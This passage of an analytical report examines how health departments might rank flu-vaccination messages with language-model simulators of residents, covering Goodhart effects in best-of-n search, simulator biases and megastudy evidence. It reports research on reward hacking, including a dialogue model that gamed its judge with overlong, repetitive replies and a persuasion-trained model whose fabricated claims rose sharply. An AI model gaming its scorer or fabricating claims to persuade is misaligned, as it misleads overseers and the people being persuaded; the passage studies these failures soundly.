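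Under their theory, the permitted KL divergence should grow with log M. The KL divergence of a best-of-n search is about log n, so the number of texts worth scoring grows at a rate between the square root of M and M, ignoring constants. A health department with a trained predictor could use this to guide how much it expands its search as its archive grows. This guide has no obvious counterpart for role-played residents, because their answers do not come from a known number of comparisons between messages.

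### Ways to limit the search

The simplest remedy is to stop early, which in the flu example means scoring about 30 texts instead of 1,000. The department could also score all 1,000 and pick one at random from the top tenth, a method called quantilisation. About five of those 100 texts are bad, and the other 95 have an expected effect of 1.7 points. The expected result is 0.95 × 1.7 − 0.05, or about 1.5 points, which is as good as the best result from stopping early and far better than the −1.0 from taking the top text.

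Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study adjustable versions of best-of-n. In soft best-of-n, the chance of choosing a text is proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches always taking the top-scoring text. In best-of-Poisson, the number of texts is random. This method has only one setting to tune and comes very close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence. Their algorithm HedgeTune looks for the setting at which true quality stops rising.

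One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a score that was misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true quality than taking the top-scoring answer. Another test used small reward models, trained on labels from a larger one, to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning λ kept true quality near its peak in cases where it rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, but when the reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting ignored its scores.

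Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true quality can change direction at most once as the search gets stronger, but this is too broad as stated. Suppose texts work only if they score between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 1 in 100,000. The highest-scoring text then works 92% of the time when chosen from 7 texts, 1% of the time from 1,000, and almost always from a million. The theorem does hold if quality rises and then falls only once as scores increase. When it doesn't hold, a tuning method that looks for a single peak may stop at the wrong one.

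HedgeTune has a more practical drawback for the department, which is that it needs a sample of texts whose scores and true quality are both known. For flu messages, the department would have to test many texts in human experiments, the expense that simulation was meant to avoid. A sample of 50 would usually contain no bad text, and the algorithm would then have no basis for stopping the search.

When a department trains a writing model, it can also penalise KL divergence to keep the model's texts close to those it wrote originally. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, this worked no better than stopping the training early. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when scoring errors are heavy-tailed. A model can write ordinary texts nearly all the time and, very rarely, one whose score is far too high. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while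 its KL divergence is close to zero and its true quality is no better than before.

Collecting new human judgments during training addresses the problem more directly. The 2022 study calculates the effect of splitting the same total distance into k stages and training a new reward model on new human judgments at each stage. Under its simplifying assumptions, this adds β × d × log k to the final quality, so the gain is largest for scorers with a large β. The regressional loss stays the same.

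### Telling the two accounts apart

A department can test texts from several score bands on people and plot the average human effect against the score. Under the regressional model, the points lie on a straight line with slope r², or 0.22 in the flu example. A bend or fall at high scores suggests extremal Goodhart. Each reader needs to see only one random text from a band, so the department doesn't have to measure every text precisely.

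The bands have to be narrow at the top because, in the example with 1,000 texts, only the top five show the fall. The top tenth averages 1.5 points above the ordinary text, compared with about 1.65 if there were no bad texts, and no affordable experiment would detect that difference. A bend can also have other causes. Human effects may level off because most willing people have already decided to get vaccinated, or the simulator may be noisier for some kinds of text that often score high, such as jokes.

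The department could also run searches of different sizes and test the winners. The regressional account predicts that the human effect keeps rising, ever more slowly, as searches grow, while the extremal account predicts that it peaks and then falls. Each search would have to be repeated many times, because at 100 texts about 61% of searches in the example end with a good text and the rest with a bad one. Even then, the regressional gain from 100 texts to 1,000 is only 0.7 points, and detecting it in vaccination rates would take about 84,000 people per group. Detecting the extremal fall of 2 points would take about 10,000 per group. With a modest experiment, the department could therefore detect a steep fall but could not show that the effect was still rising. The results also would not show what happens in searches larger than those tested.

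Scoring the winners with a second simulator that played no part in the search costs much less. If the second score falls while the first keeps rising, that is a strong sign that searching further lowers the real effect. A growing gap between the scores is weak evidence alone, because the regressional account also predicts it.

This check misses more when the two simulators share more of their errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models from four families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries would, and compared the results with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, but disagreement among them still helped identify errors. When Zerhoudi excluded the 20% of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most, the share that were off by more than 10 percentage points fell from 63.7% to 54.8%, counting only comparisons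 with a clear verdict.

About two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi compared countries. Subtracting the control average likewise removes an error that affects all texts equally, but not one tied to something in the winning text, such as its heavy use of guilt. A search for high scores favours texts with that second kind of error. If the second score falls, the department has good reason to stop searching. If both scores rise, it still has to test the winner on people.

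## What persuades people and what persuades simulated people

Some of a simulator's errors have no influence on which text wins. To see which ones do, write a text's score as

score = a + k × V + b × x + noise,

where V is the text's human effect and x is how much of some feature, such as guilt, the text contains. The constant a is an error that all texts share, and k stretches or shrinks every effect alike. The constant b is the number of points by which the simulator overrates each unit of the feature. The expected difference in score between two texts is then

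k × (V₁ − V₂) + b × (x₁ − x₂).

The shared error a cancels out, so errors common to all candidates do not change the ranking. If b is zero, any positive k also leaves the ranking unchanged. But a nonzero b can reverse it. If k is 1 and b is 1.5, a text with no guilt and a human effect of 3 points scores 3, while a text with two units of guilt and a human effect of 1 point scores 4 and ranks higher.

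*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of the effects in a human experiment, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. Such distortion affects which text is chosen only if it differs from text to text. Hullman and colleagues point out that even a simulator with low prediction error can give badly biased results if its errors are correlated with the variable under study, which for the health department is the wording of the text. If a search generates new texts, it can keep adding a feature that the simulator scores too highly for as long as the score rises.

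### Replies that changed someone's mind

The features that simulators misjudge are easiest to find by comparing how people and models reacted to the same arguments. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters mark replies that change their view with the Greek letter delta. The researchers took 2,262 posts in which a direct reply had earned a delta without further discussion, and matched each successful reply with a random unsuccessful one to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs.

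Eight language models then judged each reply separately. In the main condition, each model was instructed to play the original poster and answer yes or no to whether the reply had changed its view. The prompt included the post but no profile of the person who wrote it.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

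where p is the share of judgments that match and c is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Half the replies had succeeded, so c is 50% however often a model answers yes. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which means that the models agreed with the posters on 54 to 59% of replies. Anyone who used these answers to pick one reply from each pair, tossing a coin when the two answers were the same, would also have picked the successful reply 54 to 59% of the time.

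These figures are low partly because the outcome is hard to predict. Each delta records one person's decision, and a poster may have been persuaded later in the discussion by a reply that has no delta. A campaign depends on the average reaction of many people, which varies less.

The models also differed in how often they accepted replies as persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted failed replies in 37.6% of all its judgments, while GLM-4.7 wrongly rejected successful ones in 30.9%. A general tendency to accept replies works much like the constant a and does not by itself favour one text over another. A greater worry for the department is that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so a second simulator may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

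To find out which features mattered, Chen and colleagues fitted one regression to the posters' decisions and another to the models' answers. An odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature succeeded more often.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, posters | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that differ from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
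| Assertive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points and other formatting | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

People and models differed most clearly in how they responded to new content. Posters more often changed their minds when a reply raised something their post had not mentioned, whereas replies that stayed close to the post did better with the models. Assertive wording helped persuade people and made no detectable difference to the models, but the gap is small, and two separate regressions do not test whether people and models differ.

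The paper also concludes that models are more responsive to formatting, but its numbers hardly support this. The odds ratios for models and posters are almost equal, and the posters' ratio just missed significance in a regression with an eighth as many judgments.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model label the replies as appealing to reason, emotion, credibility or a mixture. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of simulated ones. There were only about 60 of these replies, 1% of the data, and even with people they did worse than the average reply, which by design succeeded half the time. Replies that combined all three appeals persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of simulated ones, and other mixtures that included credibility also persuaded the models more easily than people.

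The finding on emotion may not hold everywhere. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes live debates between people and a model, in which emotion and personal stories were the human tactics most likely to shift the model's stance. The model was arguing over several turns instead of playing a stranger who reads one reply, and either its role or the number of turns could have affected the result.

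All eight models were harder to persuade when the prompt asked them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of role-playing the poster. The weight they gave to most features also moved closer to the weight people gave. Persuasion fell more for replies that used reasoning (about 24 to 26 percentage points) than for the rest (14 to 20), so switching from role-play to prediction could change which of two texts with similar scores wins.

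A search that exploited these differences might produce messages that repeat phrases from the profiles, list many credentials and omit emotional appeals. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues ran no such search, but researchers have seen similar behavior in related tasks. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that training against a small judge model produced replies that were far too long, needlessly reaffirmed what the other speaker had said or repeated recent turns word for word. These tricks worked less well on a stronger model not used in training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a prosecutor in a simulated courtroom to change a stubborn simulated juror's belief, and fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

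### When a different text brings a different reader

In a human experiment, random assignment makes the groups alike before anyone reads a text, and reading it cannot change a person's age or medical history. A language model has only a short profile and the text, and it fills in the rest of the person from both. Pairing the same profile with two different texts can therefore produce answers from two different kinds of simulated people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift and treat it as confounding, because something other than the message differs between the conditions.

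In their analysis, the average simulated answer is

the sum over types of person of (that type's answer to the text) × (that type's share, given the profile and the text).

In a randomised experiment with people, the share of each type of reader depends only on the profile, but in a simulation the text can change it too. Suppose a profile says only "woman, 60", and that women who get a flu vaccine every year answer 80 and the others answer 30, whatever they read. Without a text, half the simulated women are regulars and the average is 55. A text that begins "Time for your yearly flu jab again" suggests that the reader is a regular, so the share of regulars rises to 60%. This raises the average by 5 points, to 60, without changing anyone's mind.

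Lin and colleagues looked for drift using negative controls, which are questions about things the experiment should not change, such as a simulated person's race or citizenship. In one experiment, the simulated people read a leading statement before answering a political survey question. In two others, they talked with a chatbot that praised or criticised a particular book or film. The researchers mostly used 100 profiles, which at first gave only age and sex, and ran each 30 times per condition. They asked every question in a separate copy of the conversation, so one answer could not influence another.

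Drift for each profile was half the sum of the absolute differences between the two conditions in the share giving each answer. Most models showed substantial drift in both the survey and the chatbot conversations. The two oldest and smallest models drifted very little when discussing films, perhaps because they infer less about a person from context, although one of them drifted more than any other model in the survey.

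Two things weaken the evidence. With 30 answers per condition, chance alone gives an average distance of about 0.1 on an evenly split yes/no question, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is biased upwards. Some control questions also asked about political views, and a leading statement might change real people's answers to those.

The researchers' partial remedy is to fill in the profile before comparing conditions. After each condition, they asked the simulated person for a missing detail, picked one answer at random from across both conditions, and wrote it into the profile for both. They repeated this with new details until the two groups looked more alike. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models, but adding answers to questions closely related to the subject then reduced it. This matters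 for the health department because its profiles contain only age, sex, education and income.

The estimated effects changed in the early rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues had no human results to compare them with, so they could not check whether the effects had settled on the right values. Fuller profiles also make the answers more uniform, which reduces the distance that chance produces, so part of the fall in measured drift may be an artefact. For GPT-OSS-20B, the remedy made little difference in the conversations.

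Another approach is to tell the model what the experiment varies. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that this restored plausible demand curves in a pricing experiment. However, the simulated person may answer differently when the prompt reveals that it is in an experiment.

A search that exploited drift would return texts written for people who already intend to get vaccinated, such as texts that thank readers for last year's visit or assume that the appointment is a habit. Lin and colleagues observed drift but not its exploitation, because they compared fixed conditions and did not run a search. The department can easily check for this problem by asking its simulated residents, after each text, whether they had a flu vaccine last year. A text sent this autumn can't change the true answer, so if the share saying yes rises well beyond sampling noise, part of the score probably comes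 from the text changing who is being simulated.

### Effects inferred from similar words

A simulator may also judge an unfamiliar message by its resemblance to familiar ones. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested this with invented facts about people, such as "listening to unicorn voices" or "having a dinosaur companion". They gave four models fabricated research papers in which one invented fact raised life satisfaction and another lowered it. They also wrote five phrases that the papers did not mention, whose wording ranged from close to the first fact to close to the second. The models then predicted the life satisfaction of people whose profiles included one of the seven phrases.

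Predictions from GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 moved smoothly across the phrases between the two ends, whereas a model that used only what the papers reported would have changed its predictions only at the ends. LLaMA 3.3 showed the same pattern, but weaker and noisier, and the slope for Claude 3.5 Haiku was too flat to distinguish from the control. Swapping which end was good reversed the slope, and papers about unrelated invented facts produced no slope.

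This shows that some models extend an effect to things with similar names, but not that they are wrong to do so. An invented fact has no true effect, and a person who had read the same papers might also guess from the resemblance. The evidence of error comes from the main part of the study, where the models predicted the life satisfaction of 64,000 real people in 64 countries. They overstated the importance of education, which public discussion often links to success, and understated the importance of income and perceived freedom. The models are now old, and the study used descriptions of people rather than messages.

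Correcting such an error through the prompt can have side effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku had overestimated life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa. When the researchers told it that satisfaction there tends to be lower, its predictions for the region improved, but its predictions for countries the prompt did not mention also changed.

A similar shortcut may connect attitudes with actions. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* took climate messages already tested on people and edited them to remove or reverse their persuasive force. Reversing a message about the scientific consensus lowered its simulated effect on belief by 4.5 points, as one would expect. But its simulated effect on action fell by only 1.3 points, and removing its persuasive force raised the effect on action by 3.5 points.

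The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real people. Among simulated people, it was 0.39 with a plain prompt and 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour. Yet the second prompt gave the most accurate estimates of treatment effects overall, so an overly strong link between belief and action cannot be the only problem with the simulations.

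A search that exploited these associations would give the department texts full of words that usually accompany good health, such as "protection" and "community", or arguments that change opinions without getting anyone to a clinic. A text with the clinic's address and opening hours might score lower than these. This is also an inference, because no one in either study searched for high-scoring messages.

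Many learned predictors turn a text into a long list of numbers and fit a regression from those numbers to past human results. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) shows that such predictors can reverse a true relationship when the outcome lies outside the range in the training data. In the paper's example, a predictor is trained on how people perform after no sleep loss and after moderate sleep loss. For severe sleep loss, it predicts roughly the same performance as for moderate loss, because that description is the most similar. The usual test on randomly held-out examples misses this error because most of those examples lie inside the range. A department searching for a text better than any in its archive needs a prediction outside the range, which is one way extremal selection can go wrong.

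### A taste for model-written text

Departments often let a language model write some of the candidates, and models tend to rate model-written texts more highly than people do. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (*AI–AI bias*, 2025) gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by a model, and had them recommend one item from each pair. Research assistants also chose between the descriptions, without knowing who had written them.

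| Descriptions by GPT-4 | Models chose them | People chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

There were only 13 assistants, six for each kind of item, and they could also say they had no preference. The gap for products is still too large to dismiss, but there was no gap for film summaries written by the older GPT-3.5.

If each model favours its own writing, the department could avoid the bias by using one model to write and another to simulate. This wouldn't work if all the models prefer the same writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data and found almost no sign that models favour their own writing. They chose their own texts only 1.9 percentage points more often than the texts' general appeal and the models' habits would predict, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.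 All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest, but the counts are public.

Other recent results conflict on whether models favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's medical answers, and each placed its own higher than the others did, by 1.22 positions on average. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that, of 20 models, eight favoured their own, nine favoured the other answer and three showed no clear preference. Changing the simulator may therefore remove part of the bias for some models, but it does not remove any preferences the models share.

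That shared taste appears in other kinds of writing too. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers preferred research papers written by models, which had shorter sentences and a more varied vocabulary than papers by people. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge strongly favoured model-written stories, but human judges did not. On some measures the model judge gave every model-written story the same score, so those scores would not help anyone choose among them. But *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, found no such taste: without labels, models chose the AI-written text about half the time, and they chose it less often when a label correctly identified it as AI-written.

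If one model wrote all 25 flu texts, any bonus for its style would be roughly the same for each and would hardly affect the ranking. The bonus matters when staff and a model both contribute texts, or when a model repeatedly rewrites a text that a person wrote. The rewrites could then keep scoring higher because of their style without becoming more persuasive to people. Laurito and colleagues found the simplest form of this bonus with products, where models usually chose GPT-4's description over the human one and people usually did not. But their models were choosing as shopping or research assistants, so it is still an inference that a model would favor the same style when answering as a 60-year-old nurse.

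The department could have one model rewrite every candidate in the same style before scoring. In an experiment that Żatuchin cites, this reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. The department would then have to send the rewritten version of the winner, because the simulator scored that version.

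## Choosing among ready-made interventions: 70 survey experiments and 15 megastudies

A simulator can overrate certain features and still rank most ordinary messages well. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested how well GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, predicts the results of past experiments with people. Their study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Hewitt and colleagues described an earlier version, with slightly different data, in an August 2024 working paper.

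The main archive in the *Nature* version holds 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments, committing to their plans before collecting data. GPT-4 received each experiment's design, the answer scales and profiles of invented participants. According to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a report in the German newspaper taz, the profiles gave age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. Ashokkumar and colleagues then compared the simulated answers across conditions, as the health department does with its flu texts.

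A second archive holds 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that each test many interventions with a common control group and outcome. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* describes two well-known examples. One was a field experiment that assigned 61,293 members of a fitness chain to 53 programmes meant to increase gym visits, and counted those visits. The other was a survey experiment that tested whether 25 short online interventions reduced partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes among 32,059 Americans.

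Megastudies are much closer to the department's problem than the main archive is, because they compare interventions that share a goal and measure every participant in the same way.

### From 0.85 to 0.27

The 2024 version reported these correlations between GPT-4's predictions and the effects measured in people:

| Human results | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 476 effects in the 70 survey experiments | 0.85 |
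| Effects from unpublished survey experiments | 0.90 |
| Effects within survey megastudies | 0.47 |
| Effects within field megastudies | 0.27 |

The second row makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was just recalling results from its training data, since it could not have read the unpublished studies. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, and with several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It again found lower correlations in the megastudies.

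The last two rows matter most for the department. A simulator can do well on a mixed archive just by telling the topics apart, as with the flu, blood donation and smoking campaigns, or by recognising which side a text is on.

In an invented example, half the texts in an archive argue for a policy and raise support by 5 points on average, while the other half argue against it and lower support by 5. Within each half, the effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. A simulator that scores every text +5 or −5, based only on which side it takes, reaches a correlation of 5/√(5² + 2²) = 0.93. It can't help anyone choose among texts on the same side, because it gives them all the same score, and all 25 flu texts are on the same side. We can't tell from the figure of 0.85 alone how much of GPT-4's success came from easy contrasts of this kind.

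The megastudy correlations probably understate GPT-4's skill, because the human results contain sampling noise too. If N is the noise in a text's measured effect on people, then

measured r = true r × √(Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N))).

With 1,000 readers per flu text and a yes/no outcome, the sampling noise N has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, while the real differences between texts have a standard deviation of 2 points. This noise would make a simulator whose true correlation is 0.47 appear to have a correlation of 0.37.

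Noise might also explain some of the gap between survey and field megastudies, but to lower the correlation from 0.47 to 0.27 on its own, it would have to add twice as much variance as the real differences between interventions do. Another likely reason is that field megastudies record what people do, while simulated people only give answers. Simulated people can also link attitudes to actions far more tightly than real people do.

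### What the correlations are worth in a choice

Ashokkumar and colleagues used their archives to assess intervention selection, pilot testing and the search for effects that need replication. A rough estimate from the 2024 correlations, under the normal model, is that the top-scoring intervention achieves about 47% of the possible gain over a random pick in a survey megastudy and 27% in a field megastudy.

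The department does better if it uses the simulator to shortlist texts and then tests those on people. The next table gives the approximate expected gain over the average text, in points, for the department's 25 flu texts at each of the two correlations. The figures are based on human effects with a standard deviation of 2 points, as before, and a human test large enough to identify the best text on the shortlist.

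| How the department chooses | r = 0.47 | r = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| One text at random | 0 | 0 |
| Top-scoring text, no human test | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Five random texts, then a human test | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Five top-scoring texts, then a human test | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Human test of all 25 texts | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Testing five randomly chosen texts on people gives a better result than sending the simulator's top choice untested, even at the higher correlation. But a shortlist from a mediocre simulator is much better than a random one, and at r = 0.27 it achieves about three quarters of the possible gain. A real human test would be less exact, which would lower the values in the last three rows.

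The *Nature* study also tested the selection of harmful material. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 could help someone find the existing social media posts most likely to lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine.

### Effects about twice too large

GPT-4 ranked treatments well in the main archive but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. According to taz, human forecasters exaggerate in the same way. In the 2024 version, GPT-4's predictions had to be multiplied by 0.56 to match the size of the real effects.

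Multiplying every effect by the same constant, as with the tripled effects in the earlier table, doesn't change their ranking, but it can change decisions that depend on their size. Suppose the department thinks a text is worth its cost only if it raises vaccination by at least 2 points. A text with a raw score of 3 points seems worth sending, but its rescaled score is only 1.7. The error is more serious in planning an experiment, because the number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A team that relied on GPT-4's raw predictions would recruit only 0.56² = 31% of the people it needed.

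The factor of 0.56 is also easy to misuse because it corrects for both a tendency to stretch every effect and ordinary regressional error. If the score is k × V plus an independent error, the best multiplier for turning scores into human effects is r²/k. With r = 0.85, random error alone would give a multiplier of 0.72. If 0.56 is the best multiplier, k is 0.72/0.56, or about 1.3. GPT-4 would then have stretched the real effects by about 30% (somewhat more if we allow for noise in the human results), and random error would explain the rest of the exaggeration.

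Random error is a bigger problem among rival texts, where r is lower, so their scores need more shrinking. The best multiplier equals r times the standard deviation of the human effects, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the main archive, r was 0.85 and the best multiplier was 0.56, so the scores were spread about 1.5 times as widely as the human effects. If the same ratio held among the flu texts, the multiplier would be 0.31 at r = 0.47 and 0.18 at r = 0.27. A text that scored 9 points above the average text would then have an expected lead with people of 2.8 or 1.6 points, compared with 5.0 if the multiplier were 0.56.

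The ratio may well differ for flu texts, and the department would need human results to find out. Without them, it can use the scores to rank the texts but can't reliably predict how many more people will get vaccinated if it sends the top-ranked one.

### Would experts or test readers choose better?

Without a simulator, a department's staff would choose a text using their judgement rather than at random. They might also ask experts or show the drafts to a few test readers.

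In the main archive, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. In the megastudies, its correlations were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The lower correlations therefore partly reflect how hard it is to predict which of several sensible interventions will work best.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, also found that a model predicted about as well as human experts, using one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Although these effects all came from one study, they did not come from interventions competing to achieve the same goal, so the correlations should be compared with the 0.85 rather than the 0.47.

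Pooling the judgments of ten experts is enough to improve policy choice by 18 percentage points, or 27%, according to an abstract reposted in The Living Library's *policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*. Those two numbers imply that the share of correct choices rises from about two thirds to about five sixths. Under the normal model, a simulator with r = 0.47 orders 66% of random pairs correctly, which is close to the experts' starting rate. This comparison doesn't establish that ten experts beat GPT-4, because some of those policies may have been easier to tell apart than the interventions in a megastudy.

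In *When Predicting Climate-Relevant Intervention Effectiveness, Academics Outperform the Public*, 242 academics, 574 members of the public and small groups of officials and climate communicators forecast the effects of 11 climate interventions. The academics did better than the public but no better than a simple heuristic, so asking experts is not always worth the effort. Tests of simulators should also include a simple heuristic as a baseline, since it takes even less effort to use than a simulation.

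Simulated respondents would most obviously replace test readers, who in a common form of pretest read draft messages and rate how persuasive each one seems. Daniel O'Keefe reviewed such pretests in *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018) and found that they picked the more effective of two messages only about 58% of the time. Under the normal model, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, close to GPT-4's 0.27 in field megastudies and well below its 0.47 in survey megastudies. The comparison is loose because the messages were different, but a department that now relies on these ratings would probably choose messages about as well with a simulator, and might choose better.

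The reason may be that people are poor judges of what persuades them. Readers can rate a text about a grandmother in hospital as very persuasive and then do nothing. A randomised experiment avoids this weakness of ratings by comparing what people think or do after reading different texts.

The department can also use both sources. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Suppose the simulator and a group of experts each have a correlation of r with the human effects, and their forecasts have a correlation of c with each other. After both sets of forecasts have been put on the same scale, their average has a correlation of

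r × √(2 / (1 + c)).

With r = 0.47 and c = 0.5, the averaged forecast has a correlation of 0.54, and the expected edge from 25 flu texts rises from 1.8 to 2.1 points. If the model and the experts made independent errors, c would be 0.22 and the edge would be 2.4 points. Experts who had consulted a language model before forecasting would add less. The two sets of forecasts need to be on the same scale, because otherwise the more widely spread set would dominate the average.

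### Newer models and other tests

GPT-4 is an old model, but most tests of newer models don't measure whether they choose interventions better. *LLMs in the Lab* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with human data on a mathematical reasoning task and a social judgment task. All three got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size, and Perplexity came closest to the human results. A rescaling factor from one model therefore shouldn't be carried over to another. Results from two tasks are still weak evidence of how well a model would rank 25 rival texts.

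The most recent test, Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found large errors of another kind. It used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, to simulate respondents to three of Pew's surveys. The simulated results were off by 12 percentage points on average, even though the model had extended profiles.

A 12-point error in the estimated level of an opinion would ruin a poll, but it does not affect the choice between messages if it is the same for every message.

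A simulator's accuracy can differ by group, and the pattern for levels may not match the pattern for effects. Pew Research Center found larger errors for Republicans and Republican leaners (16.1 points) than for Democrats and Democratic leaners (13.6), while in the *Nature* study, GPT-4 predicted effects somewhat more accurately for Republican samples. The two teams used different models and methods, so this contrast doesn't prove that the same simulator would show both patterns. It does mean that a department can't use a poll comparison to decide which residents its simulator will choose messages well for. Accuracy was lower for Black adults in Pew's test and higher for white samples in the *Nature* study, so messages meant for Black residents need particular care whether the simulator is predicting levels or effects.

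Choosing a different text for each group is harder than choosing one text for everybody because it depends on interactions, which are differences in an effect between groups or circumstances. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), the first version of the rerun that Hullman and colleagues cite, used GPT-4 as the respondent in 154 psychology and management experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to a summary in *The AI interviewer*. A simulator might therefore correctly predict that a text about grandchildren works well on average but wrongly predict that it works better on older residents.

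*The AI interviewer* also mentions a test on 276 field experiments in economics, in which language models predicted the outcome with about 78% accuracy. That task differs from the one in field megastudies, where the correlation was only 0.27. A model can often predict whether a subsidy will raise enrolment without being able to predict which of 20 letters about the subsidy will raise it most.

A good test result applies only to the model tested. Hewitt and colleagues offer a public demonstration that forecasts treatment effects, but to keep costs down it runs on GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4, and the published correlations were not measured on that model. Bickley points out that companies can also change or retire their models without notice. A department would then have to check the replacement against human results.

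### Training a simulator on past experiments

Researchers can fine-tune a general model on experimental data, which means continuing its training on a narrower set of examples, rather than wait for better general models. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments and used them for fine-tuning.

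The fine-tuned model falls between role-play and a learned predictor because it answers as an individual participant but has learned from real participants' answers in experiments. On studies entirely absent from its training data, the strongest version, Socrates-Qwen-14B, matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than before fine-tuning.

The drawback for the department is that this figure measures how close a model comes to people's answers, and a model can come much closer and still choose the wrong text. Suppose text 14 averages 61 with people and text 8 averages 60. A simulator that predicts 50 and 51 is about 10 points off and ranks them wrongly. After training, it might predict 60 and 61, only one point off on each, and still rank them wrongly. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* found a similar mismatch when researchers selected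 prompts by how well they reproduced untreated people's answers.

Fine-tuning on experiments has a better chance of avoiding this, because the training data include people's answers under different treatments. Kolluri and colleagues also trained models on some of the conditions in a study and found that they generalised especially well to the remaining ones. A department could do the same by testing ten of its 25 texts on residents, training the simulator on the answers and using it to rank the other 15. The department would have to compare within-set correlations before and after training to find out whether this improves the choice.

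### Interventions that nobody had tuned to the model

The interventions in these archives were written for experiments with people, and nobody had rewritten them to raise GPT-4's predictions. The main archive covers only American samples and what people reported in surveys, and mostly material that can be put into text. Within those limits, the results show how a simulator performs under mild optimisation pressure, when the search can only choose from a finished list.

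That makes them good evidence about regressional Goodhart but poor evidence about extremal Goodhart. In the earlier example, one text in 200 triggered an error large enough to make it outscore every ordinary text. If megastudy interventions triggered such errors at the same rate, a set of 53 would have only a 23% chance of including one that did. Even if all 606 effects came from different interventions, only about three would trigger such errors, too few to estimate how often the errors occur or how much harm they do.

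## Messages written for and trained on role-played audiences

In three experiments, researchers had a role-played audience compare messages written for the study instead of ready-made interventions. In one of these, they also trained the model that wrote the messages on the audience's choices. In all three, they then asked people for their own judgments.

### Picking one of 30 messages

*Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2023) tests a method called Explore-Generate-Simulate in eight situations. In one, an airline spokesperson has 30 seconds to address the press after a crash that killed two passengers. In others, a shopper haggles over a vase and a barista hopes for a tip.

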